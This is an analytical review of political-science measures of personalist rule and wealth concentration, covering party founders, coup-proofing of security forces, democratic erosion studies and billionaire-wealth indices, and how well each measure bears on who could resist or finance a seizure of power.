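Leaders who created their own party tend to start with more personal power than other leaders, and seem to gain more of it in office. Frantz and colleagues compared each leader's scores from different years in office. For founders, each additional year in power raised the score by about 1.2 per cent on average, or roughly 10 per cent over eight years. For leaders whom a party had chosen, time in power made no detectable difference. Founders still gained more after the researchers adjusted for the leader's initial score, the age of the party and the democracy, and the initial strength of both democracy and the party system.

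This growth is modest and comes entirely from the two expert ratings, the only parts of the index that can change. Experts who watched a founder attack the courts may have rated his party as more personal than they otherwise would have.

But there are good reasons to expect some real growth. A new party often has little identity apart from its leader, and its senior members would struggle to win elections without him. They also have less experience working together, which makes it harder for them to organise against him. Politicians in an established party can expect careers that outlast the current leader. Frantz mentioned Boris Johnson, whose Conservative colleagues in Britain eventually acted against him.

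*How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls the election of leaders who created their own parties a "red flag for democracy", because party creation is so informative and easy to observe. Nayib Bukele, for example, created the party Nuevas Ideas to run for president of El Salvador, and Frantz considers the country authoritarian from 2024.

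Emmanuel Macron does not fit this pattern. He too created a party to run for president, and Frantz accepts that it was personalist, but French democracy did not decline in the same way. She points out that Macron gave senior posts to people with relevant experience, including career civil servants, whereas leaders of personalist parties often appoint relatives and loyalists. People with careers of their own have less to lose by refusing an order. If this explains the difference, a founder's appointments in the first months would be valuable evidence, but the index does not record them. Founders are also common. If they govern in more than a quarter of the years in the data, the index will flag many leaders who will never try to take more power than the law allows.

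An established party can also fail to restrain its leader. Klasnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) argue that a party becomes less willing to punish a charismatic leader as elites grow more polarised, because punishing him loses the party votes and helps opponents it now finds much harder to accept. A low score on the index therefore does not guarantee that the party would resist a takeover by the incumbent.

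### From personal leaders to personalist parties

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) later narrowed their idea in *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*. They define party personalism as the extent to which a party is a vehicle for its leader's career, so that the leader has more control over it than other senior members do. This definition excludes the leader's public image. They found that polarisation rose when the leader of a personalist party won power, but found no effect on citizens' support for democracy.

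*The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2024) studies ruling parties. Frantz explained in the interview that they measured personalism before the leader came to power to avoid the hindsight problem in expert ratings. The book also examines other signs of a leader's dominance, such as whether he controls nominations, whether he funds the party himself and how few local branches it has. These signs bear more directly on who could refuse him, because a legislator who depends on the leader for a place on the ballot has a reason to vote as the leader wishes.

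The newer *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*, which accompanies the book, covers 1991 to 2020, the same years as the original index, and there appears to be no public update. Yoon Suk Yeol, who became South Korea's president in 2022, therefore has no score. Adding the missing years would be easier for democracies than for dictatorships, because whether a president founded a party or served in a cabinet is usually public knowledge, while a dictator's control over his security services may not be.

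### Outside the party

Frantz and colleagues excluded the leader's treatment of courts, legislatures, opposition parties and the press from the index, along with repression and the government's capacity for violence. They wanted to use the index to explain attacks on democracy, which would be circular if the score already included those attacks. But these omissions are a serious problem for estimating how many people a seizure of power would require. Two leaders with identical careers would get the same score on the eight biographical items even if one faced an independent supreme court and the other had a brother in charge of the police.

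None of the ten items concerns money either. A billionaire who pays for his own campaigns and a founder who depends on a dozen donors can get the same score, although the donors could withdraw their support.

The index also omits how many seats the ruling party holds. A leader can completely control a party with a third of the seats and still need votes from legislators who don't depend on him. Orbán's control of Fidesz was so useful to him because the party had enough seats to change the constitution. Similarly, *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* (Li and Wright, 2023) found that personalist parties made public administration less impartial, especially when they had a legislative majority.

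Richter, Llanos and colleagues instead propose watching what leaders do in office. They look for three ways in which a chief executive gains power at others' expense: managing personnel, changing institutions and using coercion. They apply the approach to El Salvador, Ghana, South Korea and Zimbabwe during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could detect a purge or a packed court that the ten items miss, but only after the leader had begun to concentrate power.

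The democratic index also cannot be combined directly with the one for dictatorships. A score of 0 on the democratic index is the average for elected leaders, whereas the other index runs from 0 to 1 and uses different evidence. Chávez moved from one dataset to the other in 2005, when Venezuela was reclassified as a dictatorship, so subtracting his earlier score from his later one would not show how much power he had gained.

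## How far measures of personal rule agree, and what they predict

Researchers can compare personal rule across many countries using several measures besides these two indices. The measures agree so little that the choice of measure can determine whether a study finds any effect of personal rule.

### Six measures compared

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) asked whether economies grow more slowly under personal rule, and tried six measures of it. Two came from Geddes, Wright and Frantz. Their older typology gives a regime one label for its whole life, while their yearly index is built from eight indicators. The political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner designed a third measure, also for autocracies. It mainly tracks the ruler's freedom from constraint by a party or the military and his hold on political office, as shown by facts such as how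 many posts he holds and whether close relatives hold any.

The other three measures also cover democracies. Polity, a dataset on political institutions, rates how far various groups can use institutions to restrain the chief executive. V-Dem's index of presidentialism combines expert ratings of whether the executive obeys the constitution and whether the courts, the legislature, official watchdogs and the election authority can act independently. Witold Henisz's veto-player measure, from a study of economic growth, counts the branches of government that can block a policy change and takes into account whether their preferences differ.

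Blattman and colleagues used each measure to classify every autocracy in a given year as either personalist or institutionalised. For each measure, the table shows its correlation with the yearly Geddes–Wright–Frantz index and the estimated effect of personalist rule, as defined by that measure, on income per person.

| Measure | Mainly observes | Correlation with the yearly index | Estimated effect on income (per cent) |
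|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner | Control of political office | 0.13 | −0.99 |
| Geddes–Wright–Frantz typology | The regime's overall type | 0.43 | −0.64 |
| Geddes–Wright–Frantz yearly index | Control of security forces, party and appointments | – | 0.12 |
| Polity | Limits on the chief executive | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| V-Dem presidentialism | Independence of courts, legislature and watchdogs | 0.23 | 0.23 |
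| Henisz | Branches of government with a veto | 0.17 | −0.86 |

Researchers largely agree about which countries are dictatorships, but not about which of those dictatorships one man dominates. Across all pairs of measures of personal rule, the correlations among autocracies run from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. Blattman and colleagues also compared eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all, and those correlations run from 0.73 to 0.92. If two measures each labelled half of all autocracies personalist, they would give the same label in 56 per cent of cases with a correlation of 0.12 and in 96 per cent with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

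Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-offs. The correlations appear to be between yes-or-no labels, which divide the autocracies in different places. Henisz's measure labels about 75 per cent of autocratic observations personalist because they have no effective veto player, while the yearly index is split at its median. Even if every observation in the top half of the yearly index were also in Henisz's 75 per cent, the correlation would be only 0.58. The actual correlation is 0.17, so the cut-offs cannot explain most of the gap.

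### What the disagreement does to a finding

Estimates of how personalist rule affects growth can depend heavily on the measure used. Blattman and colleagues used yearly data from 1960 to 2010 to compare each country before and after a change of regime type, allowing for worldwide trends and the country's income in the previous four years. With Gandhi and Sumner's measure, they estimated that income per person was about 1 per cent lower in the first year of personalist rule than it would have been under an institutionalised autocracy. With the yearly Geddes–Wright–Frantz index, they estimated that it was 0.12 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.8, which includes zero but excludes the first estimate.

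Of the six estimates in the table, only those for Gandhi and Sumner's measure and for Henisz's are statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues cautiously conclude from this that wherever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the slower growth is concentrated in the personalist ones. They also found that each estimate changed little when they restricted the sample to the countries and years that another measure covers, so the differences between the estimates seem to come from what the measures record, and not simply from which countries they leave out.

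All six measures broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was a personalist dictatorship, although they date its beginning and end slightly differently. They disagree about China under Mao, which the typology classes as a party regime but which scores well above average on the yearly index during the Cultural Revolution. They also disagree about Iran, both under the Shah and under the ayatollahs, and even the two Geddes–Wright–Frantz measures conflict there. One likely reason in the Shah's case is that the typology has a separate category for monarchies, so a king cannot count as personalist however completely he dominates his generals.

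Missing data are another problem. Polity gives no score for Congo in the years just after independence in 1960, when Joseph Mobutu first seized power, or during the state collapse and war of the 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers studying seizures of power would most want to include years like these.

The six measures are meant to capture things that overlap only in part, so low correlations between them are not damning. A ruler who has placed his brothers in the cabinet but has little say over army promotions would score high on Gandhi and Sumner's measure and lower on the yearly index. Such differences help in working out who could refuse to go along with a seizure of power. The yearly index bears on troops, Gandhi and Sumner's measure on ministries, and V-Dem's on the judges and officials who could declare an order unlawful. None of them bears on money or broadcasting. A researcher would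 do better to choose a measure for the resource it describes than to look for the best measure of personalism in general.

### Combined indices and coalition size

One way to handle the disagreement is to combine all the measures into one index with an item-response model, which estimates what they have in common. The inputs might include ratings of how far legislatures and courts constrain the leader, overall judgements by historians or political scientists, and figures on how long leaders last. The model gives most weight to the inputs that agree with the others. If several of them rate legislatures and courts, the index will mostly measure constraints from legislatures and courts, and a lone measure of control over the army will count for little.

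Measures based on time in office can also mislead when they apply the Herfindahl index to leaders, treating each leader's share of a regime's life like a firm's share of a market. A regime in its first year always scores the maximum of 10,000 because it has had only one leader, even if that leader is the weak chairman of a junta. Suppose he rules for ten years and a much more dominant man then takes over. After five years of the second man's rule, the shares are two-thirds and one-third, and the score has fallen to about 5,600. After ten years it is down to 5,000, although the second man may have been gathering power throughout.

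Selectorate theorists measure something different, the size of the winning coalition, which they now estimate from V-Dem's indicators. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared their measure with eight common indicators of regime type to see which best accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. They used statistical tests that compare how well rival models fit the same data. The coalition measure generally did best, including within democracies alone and within non-democracies alone.

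That supports using the measure to explain public and private goods, though not to predict coups. Because the measure is an index of institutions, it also can't show whether a ruler depends on twelve people or forty.

### Coups and uprisings in dictatorships

Most dictators who fall are toppled by people close to them, so a dictator has good reason to bring the security forces under his personal control. Song (2022), in *Dictators, personalized security forces, and coups*, found that this lowers the risk of a coup. Song argues that senior officers who owe their position to the leader share his fate, and that the leader knows more about them than they know about him. The protection disappears when the dictator leaves office, so a country with a very dominant ruler may be fairly safe from coups for decades and then much less safe when he dies.

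Plotters also have to guess what other units will do. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, argue that a coup becomes harder to coordinate once everyone knows that the leader has some loyal troops. They give the example of the Iraqi monarchy, which had none. In 1958 it mobilised army units to support the king of Jordan, but the units marched on Baghdad and overthrew it. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard, put his younger son in charge of it and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes. Neither a coup nor the uprisings of the 1990s removed him, and he ruled until the American invasion in 2003.

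Civilian organisations can protect a dictator in a similar way. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* presents evidence that dictators who create a party face fewer coups and coup attempts. Its explanation is that rulers who cannot reach a stable bargain with the rest of the military create a mass party or a paramilitary force to balance it. Rulers who come from less professional armies are more likely to do so. Creating either one is an item on the yearly index, so the index partly measures dictators' defences against coups.

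Time in office can bias all such findings, because coders seldom change a yes back to a no and long-serving rulers therefore accumulate high scores. Part of the link between high scores and few coups could arise because rulers who were never in much danger had more time to accumulate yes codings. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can be observed only while a ruler survives, and they adjust for the leader's time in office in their study of uprisings.

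That study covers dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Chin and colleagues scored each leader's hold on the security forces using five indicators similar to the military ones in the yearly index. They then examined when major nonviolent campaigns (those with at least 1,000 participants) began. Such campaigns began in only 3.8 per cent of years, and nearly 60 per cent of the regimes never faced one.

Chin and colleagues included each regime's average score in their preferred models, so the estimates reflect changes within a regime rather than differences between countries with different histories. When control of the security forces rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a campaign would begin that year fell by 1.7 to 1.8 percentage points, or nearly half the average chance. The result held when they added any of 40 other possible explanations to the model.

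Chin and colleagues think personalised forces deter protest partly by breaking up small movements early, as in Turkmenistan, where the security services dispersed protests of a few hundred people in 1995. People also stay at home because they expect the troops to shoot, and because they expect their neighbours to stay at home for the same reason. In 181 campaigns that did begin, repression rose more where the leader had greater personal control. This effect was largest in the first year and close to zero by the fifth. In Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko's eldest son sat on the Security Council, the authorities arrested at least 30,000 people during the protests of 2020 and 2021, and the security forces stayed loyal.

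Personalised forces also made a transition to democracy less likely. Chin and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in personalisation lowered the yearly chance of a transition by 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The average chance was only about 2 per cent, so it could not have fallen that far in a typical regime, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. One explanation they offer is that a personalised army tends to split when its loyalty breaks down, because the favoured units have nowhere else to go while the neglected ones may defect. The armies of Libya, Syria and Yemen split in this way after 2011.

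Using Gandhi and Sumner's measure, however, Blattman and colleagues found that riots were about 9 percentage points more likely under personalist autocracies than under institutionalised ones; the average likelihood across all countries was 25 per cent. This need not contradict the finding about uprisings, because riots are not organised campaigns and controlling political offices is different from controlling soldiers. Chin and colleagues cite Grundholm's 2020 argument that personalist dictators are more likely to be ousted during protests. That could also be compatible with their result, because if fear keeps all but the angriest populations at home, the uprisings that do occur against personalist dictators will be unusually strong.

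### Erosion and collapse in democracies

Most of the evidence from democracies concerns what elected leaders do to the limits on their own power. Using data from 1991 to 2020, Frantz and colleagues compared leaders who had created their own party with leaders a party had picked. They defined democratic erosion as a fall in a country's democracy score to at least 10 per cent below the level the leader inherited. They counted collapse, a change from democracy to dictatorship, separately.

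| Yearly outcome | Leader created the party | Party picked the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Average democracy score (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Erosion | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Collapse | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Founders were thus about three times as likely as other leaders to preside over either outcome. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for collapse, 2.9 and 1.0 per cent.) Founder status would still be a poor warning sign. More than nine in ten founders did not erode democracy by this definition. And if founders govern in about 27 per cent of years, as the earlier calculation suggested, these rates imply that more than 40 per cent of the erosion and of the collapses happened under leaders who had not founded their party.

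The number of events is also small. Frantz and colleagues count 91 instances of erosion, but under only 27 leaders, because a leader who has pushed the score down by 10 per cent usually stays in office with the score still low. There were 34 collapses. If coders had judged a handful of these leaders differently, the gap could have changed noticeably.

The raw comparison also does not account for the possibility that weak democracies with weak parties are more likely to elect founders. Frantz and colleagues therefore estimated models that compare leaders within the same country and adjust for worldwide trends and the age of the democracy. Some versions also adjust for how democratic the country was, and how well established its parties were, when the leader took office. These models use the full ten-item index instead of party creation alone. A one-standard-deviation increase in personalism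 raised the yearly probability of erosion by 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points and the probability of collapse by about one point. The estimate for collapse held up when the models also accounted for populism.

For erosion, the models drop the years after a leader first crosses the 10 per cent line. If those years were kept, the estimates would be more than three times as large, which suggests that repeated years under the same few leaders may contribute a lot to the raw gap. The size of the adjusted effect is also in some doubt. The curve that Frantz and colleagues plot rises from just over 1 per cent at a personalism score of −1 to about 2.2 per cent at a score of 1. This is little more than half a percentage point per unit of the score, or about one standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1.4 or 1.5.

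Their estimates for the overall level of democracy also depend on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-standard-deviation increase in personalism lowers the score by 0.029 in the simplest model, by 0.015 after adjusting for what the leader inherited, and by 0.007 after accounting for the country's democracy score in the previous two years. All three estimates are statistically significant. It seems fairly safe to conclude that personalism is a warning sign in democracies, but the strength of that sign is much less certain.

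### Who is seizing power from whom

The same mechanism could explain why founding a party goes with fewer coups in dictatorships and more erosion in democracies. When the people around a leader owe their careers to him and have little experience of acting without him, they are less able to remove him or to stop him taking more power. Saddam Hussein's guard, for example, protected him against a coup, but it would have been just as useful for arresting his remaining rivals.

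Anyone claiming that personal rule raises the risk of a seizure of power therefore needs to specify who would seize it. Most of the 34 democratic collapses in the data were power grabs by the leader in office, but Frantz and colleagues note that some were military coups, citing the removal of Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019 as an example. If personalism makes power grabs more likely and coups less likely, counting them together will understate both effects.

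Cause and effect can also run the other way, because leaders gather power in response to danger. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who expects a coup will shrink the winning coalition by purging it, while one who expects a popular revolt will enlarge it to win back support. To test this, they first estimated each leader's risk of a coup or revolution from the leader's health and experience, the state of the economy and the existing institutions. They then used these estimates to predict how institutions would change.

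The evidence supported them. The estimated risks of coup and revolution predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. When both risks were high, institutions became volatile, and it was hard to predict whether they would become more or less democratic. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also think that medium-sized coalitions are the least stable, because their members benefit less than members of small or large ones. Members who expect to keep their places may support either a purge or a liberalisation. If they are right, the danger of an incumbent takeover need not rise steadily as the coalition shrinks.

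Under this theory, leaders forestall many plots before they become attempts, so a dataset of coup attempts omits much of the danger that leaders were responding to. A year with a purge and no coup attempt may have been more dangerous for the leader than it looks.

Failed coups can have the same effect on personal rule. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first governed with a council of twelve officers. After some of them took part in a failed coup in 1975, he purged the council, abolished it in 1977 and moved members of his own tribe into sensitive army posts. A leader learns from a failed coup which of his colleagues are disloyal, and the rest become afraid to attempt another. He learns much less about his inner circle from an assassination attempt by an outsider.

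A high personalism score and a rising one can mean opposite things about coups. A score that has been high for years suggests that few people are in a position to remove the leader. A recent sharp rise may be a sign that somebody has tried to, or that the leader expects an attempt. A researcher who includes only the level of personalism in a model will miss this difference.

### Predicting a takeover from its own results

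A measure cannot predict an event that it already includes. Several items on the yearly index for dictatorships describe an incumbent takeover that has partly or wholly happened. When Kim Il-sung's party became a rubber stamp, for example, he had already removed one of the limits on his power. A study that used the index to "predict" such a step in the same year would be counting one event as both predictor and outcome.

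Using the previous year's score only partly solves this problem. A ruler who already scores yes on nearly every item has few limits left to remove, so very high scores might be followed by fewer new takeovers, which would not mean the country had become safer. The index is therefore better for measuring how many obstacles to an incumbent takeover remain than for predicting one. The problem is less serious for coups, because other people carry them out against the leader and no item on the index records them.

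V-Dem's index of presidentialism has the same weakness in democracies. A leader who packs the courts and takes over the election authority will score higher on it. Those are also some of the main ways leaders erode democracy, so a researcher would learn little by using the index to explain erosion.

Frantz and colleagues designed their index for democracies with this objection in mind. Their main reply is that most of its items predate the leader's time in office. They also think the expert rating of the party can be treated as independent of attacks on democracy, because it does not cover how the leader behaves towards courts, the press or the opposition.

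The reply succeeds for the raw gap between founders and other leaders. Records show whether a leader created a party before winning office, and founders still presided over democratic erosion three times as often. Weak democracies may elect more founders, but that would be confounding rather than circularity.

It is less convincing for the adjusted estimates, because they use the whole index, including both expert ratings, which hindsight may have biased. The democracy scores that define erosion also come from V-Dem and depend heavily on expert judgement. An expert who thinks badly of a leader could raise the personalism score and lower the democracy score, which would create a correlation even if personalism had no effect.

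This bias is probably small, since the two ratings have fairly low weights in the index. But only those ratings can change while a leader is in office, so the bias is a much bigger concern for findings about leaders who become more personalist in power than for findings about which leaders were personalist to begin with.

The raw comparison therefore uses a clean measure but doesn't adjust for the condition of the country. The main adjusted models do adjust for it, but their measure is not entirely clean. The most direct test would be to rerun the adjusted models with only the eight biographical items and see how much of the 1.4-point effect on erosion remains.

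## Concentration of wealth

The indices of personal rule leave out money, although plotters can use it to pay soldiers, bribe legislators or build a new party. A sitting leader can draw on the state budget. Anyone else needs a private source, and in many countries a few people hold a large part of the private wealth. Most inequality statistics measure how unevenly a whole population shares income or wealth, not how few people could finance a plot.

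### Top shares and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure is the share of a country's wealth that its richest people hold. Researchers usually report it for the top 1 per cent, but this group is far too large to conspire. In a country with 50 million adults, the top 1 per cent has 500,000 members, whereas the top 0.001 per cent has 500.

Economists now estimate wealth shares for very small groups, at least globally. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 report, the top 0.001 per cent worldwide, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4 per cent of all wealth in 1995 and now hold more than 6 per cent. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that their fortunes average almost €1 billion. But these people live in many states, so the global share is little help in estimating how many of them it would take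 to seize power in any one country.

The Gini coefficient is a much commoner summary of inequality. It runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything, and some researchers multiply it by 100. Suppose a country has 10 million adults. A top group owns a fifth of all the wealth, divided equally among its members, and everybody else shares the rest equally. In this simple case the Gini coefficient is the top group's share of the wealth minus its share of the population:

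Ten people: 0.2 − 0.000001 = 0.199999

Ten thousand people: 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199

| Measure | Ten people own a fifth | Ten thousand people own a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Share of the top 1 per cent | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| Share of the ten richest people | 20% | 0.02% |
| Fewest people who own a tenth of all wealth | 5 | 5,000 |

The Gini coefficient barely distinguishes wealth concentrated in five people from wealth concentrated in five thousand, although five people could coordinate more easily. The two values differ by only 0.001, a difference much too small to detect in real data. The share of the top 1 per cent is hardly better, because both groups fit inside it. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, acknowledge that a high Gini coefficient might come from a very small elite or from a large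 upper class.

### The material power index

Some political scientists have tried to measure the advantage of the very rich more directly. Winters and Page (2009), in *Oligarchy in the United States?*, argue that oligarchs can get their way without holding office or conspiring. Their material power index compares the average member of a top group with the average person in the bottom 90 per cent:

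Index = average wealth of the top group ÷ average wealth of the bottom 90 per cent

The index can also use income. In the invented country above, the index would be about 250,000 for the group of ten and 250 for the group of ten thousand, so it separates two cases that the Gini coefficient does not distinguish.

Jeffrey Winters's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) gives index values for the United States. By income, people just above the 90th percentile scored between four and seven, scores in the top 0.1 per cent started at 125, and the very top reached about 10,300, which he compares to the position of Roman senators. By wealth, the richest Americans scored 30,000, or 50,000 when he excluded the value of people's homes. Homes make up much of what ordinary families own, so excluding them can raise the index by two-thirds without anyone at the top becoming richer.

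Winters argues that one very rich person can match the resources of tens of thousands of citizens, who would have to organise and stay organised for years to do the same. He writes that no precise formula converts wealth into power, and that somebody with $1 billion to spend on politics may not be a thousand times more powerful than somebody with $1 million.

His main example is the American income tax. Congress at first taxed only the top 1 per cent, and the highest rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. By 1921, Americans with incomes above $1 million were filing returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate, though a recession must account for some of that drop. Congress then cut taxes on the rich three times in the 1920s, and more of the burden fell on a merely affluent group about a hundred times as large.

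This is decent evidence that the very rich can block a threat to their fortunes, and Winters thinks protecting those fortunes is the one interest they all share. It is much weaker evidence that they could seize power. Each millionaire could hire a lawyer and refuse to file without consulting the others, but lawyers can't mobilize troops. Winters points out that rich people once commanded armed men. They disarmed when modern states began to protect their property, and some hire militias again where that protection fails. Money might therefore be a better substitute for soldiers in a weak state than in a strong one.

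### Billionaire wealth as a share of GDP

Lists of billionaires name individuals, which makes them more useful than surveys for finding a small group. To compare countries, researchers usually add up the fortunes in each and divide by GDP. vtmade's *The $19.64 Trillion Club and What It Actually Looks Like Inside*, a personal data project based on Forbes magazine's list in April 2026, takes its title from the world total. vtmade (2026) also gives the American share as 42.5 per cent and the Chinese total as $2.13 trillion, held by 528 people. With GDP of roughly $31 trillion in the United States and $20 trillion in China, the ratios are:

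United States: 0.425 × 19.64 = $8.35 trillion, and 8.35 ÷ 31 = 27 per cent

China: 2.13 ÷ 20 = 11 per cent

The American figure of 27 per cent is the ratio of billionaires' wealth, built up over many years, to GDP, which is what the country produces in one year. It is therefore not the share of the economy that billionaires own, and it could exceed 100 per cent. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people hold the money. A country with one fortune of $100 billion has the same ratio as an equally large economy with a hundred fortunes of $1 billion.

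Comparing the same number of people in each country solves the second problem. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) used the 2004 Forbes list and found that Russia's 26 billionaires were worth $81 billion, or 19 per cent of the country's GDP. The 26 richest Americans were worth 4 per cent of American GDP.

The ratio also doesn't measure how free the owners are to use their money. The American figure is about two and a half times the Chinese one, but an American billionaire can usually finance the president's opponents without losing his company. A Chinese billionaire would take a far greater risk by financing opponents of the Communist Party.

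### Fortunes that depend on the state

The Economist's crony-capitalism index measures billionaires' wealth from industries in which success often depends on official favour, such as telecommunications and property, as a percentage of GDP. The 2023 edition covered 43 countries with economies larger than $250 billion, according to The Star's *Malaysia drops a rung to third spot on crony capitalism index* (2023).

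Russia ranked first that year. Equilibrium's *Crony Capitalism* reports that billionaire wealth from state-dependent industries equalled about 19 per cent of Russian GDP, and that this was four-fifths of Russian billionaires' wealth. Their total wealth was therefore about 24 per cent of GDP (19 ÷ 0.8). In the United States, billionaire wealth equalled 17 per cent of GDP, with 2 per cent from state-dependent industries and 15 per cent from others. Total billionaire wealth was thus fairly similar in the two countries as a share of GDP, but the part that the index counts was much larger in Russia.

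That contrast depends on how The Economist classifies whole industries. If it counted technology as state-dependent, the American figure would triple to 6 per cent, according to Quartz (2023). A software billionaire with large defence contracts may need the government more than a property developer does, but the index would count only the developer as state-dependent. The results can also change quickly. Expats.cz's *The Economist* notes that Czechia came second in 2023 with 15 per cent of GDP, after missing the top 20 in 2021. In a country with few billionaires, revaluing or reclassifying one fortune can change the result substantially.

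The Economist's *The rise of the world’s deserving rich, despite increasing anti-billionaire sentiment* has since used a different division, in which "uncompetitive" wealth includes inheritances as well as fortunes from industries such as gambling, construction, defence and raw materials. The article acknowledges that heirs are usually not oligarchs. This division is worse for studying political power, though it may be a reasonable way to judge who deserves their money. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast by the data company Altrata that billionaires will pass $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next decade. These inheritances could raise the uncompetitive share even if nobody's dealings with the state had changed.

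It would be better to check whether each billionaire's fortune came from political connections. *Miliardari vs lide*, from IDEA at CERGE-EI, discusses a ranking of countries by politically connected wealth, but the ranking's data end in 2002. Repeating it would require investigating thousands of careers, and people often hide the connections that matter most.

None of these measures shows whether a few owners control the state or the leader controls those owners, a distinction that is important for seizures of power. An owner who needs mining licences has a reason to buy influence over officials, but officials can also threaten to withdraw the licences. A high score on the crony-capitalism index may therefore reflect either situation.

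### Missing and volatile fortunes

The most serious omission from billionaire lists is the wealth of rulers. Forbes leaves out royal families and politicians if it cannot separate their wealth from their power. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts consider this an advantage in *Billionaire Politicians* because they want to study people who became rich before entering politics. But it is a severe flaw when estimating how many people a seizure of power would require, because a president who secretly owns a bank does not have to recruit a banker.

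Vladimir Putin, the usual example of hidden wealth, does not appear on the Forbes list, although some people have speculated that he is the richest man in the world. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Economist's Crony Capitalism Index Does Not Measure Crony Capitalism* (2014) argues that such omissions bias comparisons between countries, because people hide more of their wealth where hiding it is easier or more necessary. If so, the countries with the worst cronyism will tend to look better than they are. The post also objects that the index counts personal fortunes but ignores corporate wealth. A state-dependent industry owned by many shareholders therefore adds little to the index, however much influence its firms have.

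Share prices cause a different kind of error. Statista used Bloomberg's list to estimate that billionaire wealth in Russia was almost 21 per cent of GDP on 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of that wealth was gone by 10 March, but the owners still had the same factories and mines, and the number of people whose cooperation Putin needed had probably not changed.

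The world total for billionaire wealth differs between lists. Fortune reports Altrata's figure of about $15 trillion for some 4,000 billionaires, nearly $5 trillion less than the total based on Forbes. Different valuation dates may explain part of the gap, but a country's ratio could easily be off by several percentage points.

Money held abroad also complicates the national figures. A list organised by citizenship counts a Russian's London properties as Russian wealth, though he may not be able to draw on them quickly in Russia. But a plotter might prefer foreign assets because the government cannot freeze them as easily. Counting by residence is also imperfect, since more than half of the billionaires in Singapore and London were born in another country.

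### Broad inequality and democratic erosion

The best statistical evidence linking economic inequality to threats against democracy concerns whole populations. Rau and Stokes studied 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country as eroding if expert ratings showed a decline both in the limits voters and civil society place on the government and in those placed by courts and legislatures. They included only declines that came from a power grab by the incumbent. This left 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

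In the simplest model, each extra point of income inequality on a Gini scale of 0 to 100 multiplies the odds that a country's democracy is eroding by about 1.07. The predicted annual risk is 4 per cent for Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4 per cent for the United States (38.4) and 31 per cent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

The result held in more than 100 models, including some that compared each country with itself at different times. It also held when Rau and Stokes adjusted for national income, the age of the democracy, political polarisation and the quality of the bureaucracy. They think reverse causation is unlikely, partly because inequality fell under some leaders who eroded democracy, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador.

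All those models rest on the same 23 periods of erosion, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers also report that inequality, income per person and the year together predict erosion correctly 80 per cent of the time. That is, given one country-year with erosion and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the right one in four cases out of five. This is a respectable result, but erosion was under way in only about 9 per cent of country-years, so using the model as a warning system would produce many false alarms.

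Rau and Stokes also tested the shares of income and wealth held by the top 1 per cent, the top 10 per cent and the bottom half. The top 1 per cent's share of wealth predicted erosion best, but only by a small margin. This does not show that a tiny elite is responsible, because the top 1 per cent is too large a group to count as one, and they did not test any smaller group.

They argue that people who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, legislatures and elections, so a leader who attacks those institutions can say that little is being lost. Inequality also increases polarisation, which makes voters more willing to excuse undemocratic behaviour by their own side. Neither mechanism involves rich conspirators, so inequality may help an incumbent by making many people willing to stand aside, without necessarily reducing the number who have to act.

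The study provides little evidence about coups because its main models exclude democracies that fell to them. Inequality could plausibly increase the risk of a coup if rich people who fear redistribution encourage the army to intervene, but Rau and Stokes describe the earlier statistical evidence on inequality and coups as mixed. National poverty and a democracy's young age have predicted coups much more reliably, but neither measures how concentrated wealth is.

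### Billionaires in political office

Evidence about very large fortunes is thinner. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) reports a strong correlation between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and democratic erosion in the West over the past 25 years. Naudé attributes this correlation partly to the political influence that billionaires gain from their digital platforms. But many other things also grew in Western countries over that period, so the correlation alone can't show that billionaires caused the erosion.

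Krcmaric and colleagues looked up the political careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list. They counted anyone who had sought or held a formal office, such as a seat in a legislature, a ministry or an ambassadorship, but left out 37 people who had been in politics before they became rich. They found 242 billionaire politicians, or 11.7 per cent. Nearly all had held office, and three-quarters of the positions were national.

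| Country | Billionaires | Sought or held office | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
| Hong Kong | 68 | 21 | 30.9% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
| India | 105 | 7 | 6.7% |
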